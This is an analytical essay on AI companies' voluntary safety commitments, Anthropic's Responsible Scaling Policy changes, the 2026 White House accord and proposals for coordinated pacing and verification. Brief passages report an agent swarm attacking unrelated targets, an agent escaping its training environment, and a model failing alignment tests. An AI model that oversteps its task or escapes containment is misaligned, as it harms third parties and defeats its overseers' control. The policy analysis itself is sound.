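In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. That September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group and described the commitments as interim steps while the administration worked on regulation. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

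The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy to run the model. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, apply AI to problems such as climate change, and reward outsiders who report flaws.

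It is hard to say what would break most of these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders could release new models that the promises didn't cover. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

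Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company got a point for a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, though they are also the companies with the most staff to write such documents.

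Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment may never have suited them. A company might also protect its weights well but not disclose how, since a description would help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company may have scored low because it did little or because it disclosed little.

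Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public, and the commitments carried no penalties. A company's high score doesn't show that the commitments changed its behavior, because it may have done the same things without them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, the signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most capable models. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies had committed not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases where they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

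The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework that March. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen, so by this count ten of the sixteen had published something. One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August.

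The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is much harder to check, because each company decides what level of risk is too high, what would reduce it and whether its measures are good enough. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could also set their own targets and assess their own progress.

### If-then commitments

Most of these frameworks rest on an idea that Anthropic put into practice in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an early statement of it: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Under this approach, a company whose safeguards aren't ready delays the model until they are.

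If-then commitments let people agree on precautions when they disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon gives up little by promising strong safeguards for a model that can. These commitments also take effect only when tests suggest that the risk has risen. This addresses a problem in Han and colleagues' race model, where penalties for cutting corners did good when the risk was high but held back useful development when it was low.

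According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

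The commitment is only as reliable as the test for capability X, and that test has become harder to apply. In February 2026, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in judging it to be below the threshold.

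Whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a matter of opinion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Honest people could disagree about whether automation meets that last condition, even when looking at the same year of progress.

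### Clauses about rivals

A developer that keeps an if-then commitment while its rivals ignore theirs is in the same position as Anna when she digs alone. By 2025, the three best-known frameworks all addressed this possibility.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind kept more discretion in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

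In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

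In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives two examples from version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| A model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
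|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and monitoring | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves of the weights will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace top research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, test models systematically for bad behaviour, and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong case that even a leading state or a malicious insider with full access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

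Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first row on its own but doesn't guarantee it. It says it can't commit to following all the recommendations unilaterally. Instead, it has made what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

The later changes in 2026 were smaller. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its log lists no change to the commitments about competitors in either month, and version 3.4 still includes them.

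Under both the old exception and the new commitments, Anthropic takes full precautions if its rivals do and may not if they don't. The two differ when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, which is normal because developers keep much of their work secret. Suppose it has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to be taking proper precautions. The chance that all five are is then about 59 per cent. Anthropic would still be bound if, as under the old exception, it had to be confident that a rival had defected before lowering its safeguards, but not if, as under the new commitments, it only has to raise them once it is confident that everyone is cooperating.

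### Conditional cooperation or a way out?

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

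The game theory gives this argument some support, because a conditional promise protects whoever makes it from cooperating alone. Joining a common regime could also make precautions less burdensome. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

But the clauses have the same weakness as "I'll dig if you do". They depend on what rivals do, or on what a company believes they do, so if every developer waits until it is confident that the others are following the recommendations, they can all wait forever without breaking their word. The companies have no shared document, like Anna and Ben's contract, that would start everyone's obligations at once.

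Another weakness of an exception like OpenAI's is that one careless company can weaken everyone's safeguards. Suppose five developers have safeguards of strength 10 and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards of strength 2. If the five need only keep stronger safeguards than the sixth, each could drop to 3. OpenAI's other conditions make this less likely, particularly the requirement that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase. However, OpenAI itself judges whether they are met, and each company that lowers its safeguards can say that it adds little to the danger.

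The case against unilateral restraint is also weaker than Anthropic suggests, at least in the models. In Gan's model, a lab that holds back alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, though it achieves much less than a common rule would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a slight lead should slow down in its own interest if the danger is great enough, even if its rival never does. Neither model includes Anthropic's concern that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, so the case against unilateral restraint depends heavily on how much that research is worth.

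The clauses seem to be a reasonable offer to join an agreement but a poor substitute for one. Anthropic seems to largely agree, since it writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the frontier developers.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes within the company, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. This may matter if people feel less bound by promises that others made, as Vanberg's experiment suggests.

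Some defenders say that Anthropic never promised to pause alone. One participant in the LessWrong discussion replies that it would be odd to read an unstated condition about other developers into the early description of if-then commitments. But that description includes a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that one developer pausing while others raced ahead had not yet happened. It withdrew its promise to pause openly, before it had to keep or break it. That is better than breaking the promise in secret, but it makes the promise look like an ordinary decision, which bound Anthropic only until it changed its mind. Anyone who relied on the old policy now has reason to expect that Anthropic will revise the new one if it becomes inconvenient. According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying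 [ourselves] to the mast", but a commitment reassures rivals because it limits what the company can do later.

### Publishing a policy and following it

Almost all the evidence so far concerns what companies have written. A company can publish a framework on time and then ignore it, and outsiders usually learn about lapses only if the company reports them.

Anthropic has reported some. When it reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its rules:

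- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that the policy allowed.
- It had changed its tests of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy that specified them.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so they could have understated its abilities.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up.

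Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better tests and that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The change may well have been sensible, since rushed tests are less useful. But Anthropic wrote the rule, found the lapses, judged that they posed no more than minimal risk and relaxed the rule, all without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

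Anthropic also weakened a requirement in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to withstand. The company called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that the 2023 commitments called for with significant public releases. It published one some weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, so its dispute with critics was about what the commitments meant. If a company can decide which releases count, it can postpone its obligations without formally breaking them.

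Companies have also done more than their written rules required. Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model fell below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. By April it had also met two of the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, including the launch of a set of security research projects.

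OpenAI gave up something more valuable in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but its safety chief said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". A successor came out in mid-November, but even a delay of weeks matters when companies release new models every few months. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold back, since a deceptive model could have embarrassed it and driven away customers.

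The law is starting to make companies follow the safety commitments they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine those that don't. Developers can still amend their frameworks if they publish their reasons, and the risk of a fine gives them some incentive to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with such laws, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

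### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI halted its release, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 and Seoul pledges, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

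Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, so it reads more like six parallel promises than a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. It doesn't describe any way in which one company's breach would release or harm the others.

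*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

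The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
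| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

If a company has no auditor on 1 January, the breach will be easy to recognise. Other breaches will be almost impossible to establish, because each company sets its own minimum standards, and a company that only has to "aim" to hold a board meeting can miss the date without breaking its word. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the same White House wording. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

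The auditors are still an improvement on 2023, when nobody outside the companies had any role in checking. Their value will depend on who sees their findings. Under the accord they report to the company's own board, so rivals may learn nothing about whether the company is keeping its promises. The nuclear industry's institute also keeps its inspection reports confidential, but companies inspect one another through it, and it can go to the regulator.

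| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies at the summit | 6 companies |
| A breach that outsiders could recognise | Releasing a significant new model without a safety report | Publishing no framework by February 2025 | Having no external auditor after 31 December 2026 |
| Who checks | Nobody officially | Nobody officially, though anyone can read the frameworks | An auditor that each company hires |
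| Penalty in the text | None | None | None |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned putting so much faith in self-policing, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. The accord does not restrict the race, so a company could meet every deadline while building more capable models as fast as it can. In Gan's model, labs that spend more on safety respond by building more capable models as fast as they can.

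## Proposals for AI developers to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, people at the companies that signed the White House Accord also began to propose limits on how fast the companies build AI models. They call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Like Anna and Ben's contract, a pacing agreement has to settle who must join, what obliges them to hold back, how the others can notice a breach, and what happens if they do notice one.

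### From a petition to a waiting period

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism that could slow or even pause AI development. The company offered few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, and said the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down.

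The next month, employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They don't promise to slow down themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That is useful in a stag hunt, but it is only a first step, because a developer that knows others would like a coordinated slowdown still doesn't know whether they will slow down.

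Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

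1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

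Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second and third depend on other people.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours to a general plan to slow down together. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. The agreement was close to cheap talk because it obliged nobody to do anything by a particular date. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

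Sacks had a point about the first step, since a company needs no law to let evaluators in. The second step is harder, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a rival. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI gave fuller answers. Amodei described what Anthropic would do by itself and what he wanted the law to require of everyone, while OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all labs could share.

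### What the companies have done alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The pacing rules would block a company from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

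Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work. Parekh lists several other steps. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

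How much would they slow things down? Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated this with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, after every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
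| A wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

A 14-day wait before using each new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If each new model lets them work one and a half times as fast as the last, 14 days of work with the old model would take a little over nine days with the new one, so each wait loses them less than five days. Over six generations of models, the waits would total twelve weeks but delay research by only about four.

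Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is giving up a good deal of its competitive position for a very small slowdown in AI.

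The delay may still be useful as a signal. Aumann objected to promises because a player who means to defect will make them too, but a developer that meant to race would be reluctant to give up six weeks. It is hard to judge how reluctant. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't think the steps would harm the company much.

OpenAI has also slowed down without an agreement. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

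Some critics think all of this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

### A limit that everyone can measure

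Rivals might be able to tell whether a company has exceeded a set limit, even though they can't tell whether it has kept a promise to be careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each one, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

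They did suggest a way to measure progress. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each piece of text, called a token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

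perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

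Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores, which gave its competitors a clearer idea of where it stood. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

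Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. It therefore doesn't reflect what the model gains from that stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 also differed little from GPT-4 in pretraining, although it came almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the agreement.

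A limit on perplexity could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. At that rate, progress that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure this would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap led their developers to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

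Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of about one in a million. The model that divides it into ten tokens has a perplexity of 4, and the one that divides it into eight has a perplexity of 5.7, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would avoid this problem.

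Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it looks useless by that measure. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. People would also honestly disagree about what counts as cheating, for instance when a lab trains a model to do something other than predict the next token.

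Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's worry about what labs would do while they waited. A lab could keep finding better training methods without using them on a large scale, and as these piled up, the agreement would become harder to keep. In the repeated meadow game, Anna gains 1 by staying at home in any week, but a lab that broke a perplexity limit after a year could use a year's improvements at once. Its rivals could respond with their own improvements, but only if they found out in time.

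Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues think labs should adopt such a limit if a reasonable third party judged whether they complied. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research on training methods. The labs could add other restrictions later.

### Other designs

Developers could instead limit how much computing power they spend on making models more capable, the amount that labs choose in Gan's race model. Such a limit requires a definition of which work counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that companies can't get round by relabelling their work and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything a company does would meet both conditions, but it would leave no room for extra safety research or for serving customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore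 propose a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume once they have suitable precautions. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a developer that finds something dangerous falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. If everyone pauses, it loses less by being honest. But the others have to stop because of a model they didn't build, so they may dispute the result or press for tests that are easy to pass.

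Alaga and Schuett described four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, all use the same auditor, or be required by law to test and pause.

| Proposal | Who must join | When they must hold back | Who could notice a breach | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | After it trains a model that advances the frontier | Evaluators inside Anthropic | No stated penalty |
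| The waiting period Amodei wants in law | Companies at or near the frontier | After they train a significantly more capable model | Evaluators inside each company | Whatever the law provides |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Frontier labs | When they reach a limit without enough safeguards | Not settled | Not settled |
| A limit on computing power for capabilities | AI companies, by agreement or law | All the time | Someone who can see how they use their computers | Depends on the agreement or law |
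| Coordinated pausing | Participating developers | When any participant's model fails a test | A shared auditor, in one version | Public pressure or legal penalties, depending on the version |

The waiting period is the simplest rule for a company to follow, although people could still argue about whether a model was "significantly" more capable. OpenAI's limits would come closer to controlling the danger itself, if labs found a good way to measure it.

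### Checking what happens inside a rival

Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The condition on this commitment is hard to meet because rivals can't see most of the relevant work. A company could secretly use a new model for research on the first day of its waiting period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress can make restraint collapse.

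Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they track how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If every lab published the same measurements, each could see roughly what the others were doing.

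An early trial showed that the results are difficult to share. METR, the research group that counted the Seoul frameworks, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the removal and identify which findings depended on the missing evidence.

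Rivals don't necessarily need to see that evidence themselves. If Ben can't see Anna's end of the meadow, a neighbour he trusts can tell him that she is digging without describing her spade. This kind of verdict works well for a plain question, such as whether Anthropic used a certain model in the first 14 days, but less well when the answer depends on judgement. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. A rival that already suspected Anthropic would have little reason to accept a favourable interpretation.

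### Competition law

Developers who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may legally slow its own releases, even partly because its rivals have slowed theirs. But if the companies agree to slow down, a court may treat this as an agreement to limit output, as cartels do. A court can infer an agreement from what the companies said and did, even if they signed nothing.

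The features that make a shared commitment to slow down reliable also make it look like an antitrust conspiracy. If one company says "We'll slow down if you do" and a rival publicly says "yes", the exchange sounds like an offer and an acceptance. Monitoring companies and punishing those that break the commitment also resembles how cartels stop their members from producing too much. Companies that slow down separately, without an agreement, are safer legally, but each has less reason to expect the others to keep it up.

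Good intentions are only a limited defence under antitrust law. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a professional society defended its ban on engineers competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and the argument for slowing AI development together is uncomfortably similar. Companies face less legal risk when they share safety research or develop common tests, because neither requires them to agree to produce less.

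On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). If a court accepted this, even the quick endorsements of September could be evidence against the companies. But people can support the same policy without agreeing to act on it, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule.

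Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The Lawfare article argues for clearer protection because even a mistaken fear of competition law discourages labs from working together, a problem it considers most acute for a coordinated pause. With an exemption, however, companies could use talks about safety to fix prices or divide up customers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with safety research and testing, but it would probably not be enough for a joint limit on speed, since a regulator's opinion doesn't stop customers from suing.

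A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would not need to agree with each other. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period, and this is one advantage it would have over a similar one that the labs arranged among themselves.

### If China keeps going

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers won't. Amodei takes this seriously and thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can preserve that lead in other ways, such as tighter controls on exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

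The strength of the objection depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Based on Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the main milestones by two to five months, which is much but not all of a six-month lead. Chinese developers might also slow down a little if they learn less from new American models. A modest waiting period therefore seems tolerable even if China does not slow down at all.

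Lifland thinks that a slowdown of several years is necessary, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. He and Lifland disagree more about how difficult the safety problem is than about China.

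Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". So far the US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps. Amodei mentions a hotline that the White House has established with China for reporting incidents. Each side could use it to ask about a suspected breach before responding, though it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

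### Whether the leading companies should set the pace

Some people also suspect that the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. A company with thousands of employees can more easily follow rules about evaluators, audits and risk assessments, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Part of his reply is that the law he proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

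A limit on capabilities could even work against the leaders, who would have to stop at the limit while everyone behind them caught up. They would keep an advantage only if they had built up a stock of better training methods in the meantime, which is another reason to restrict research on those methods too. By contrast, if a limit on computing power made every company cut its spending on capabilities by the same proportion, the largest would still spend the most.

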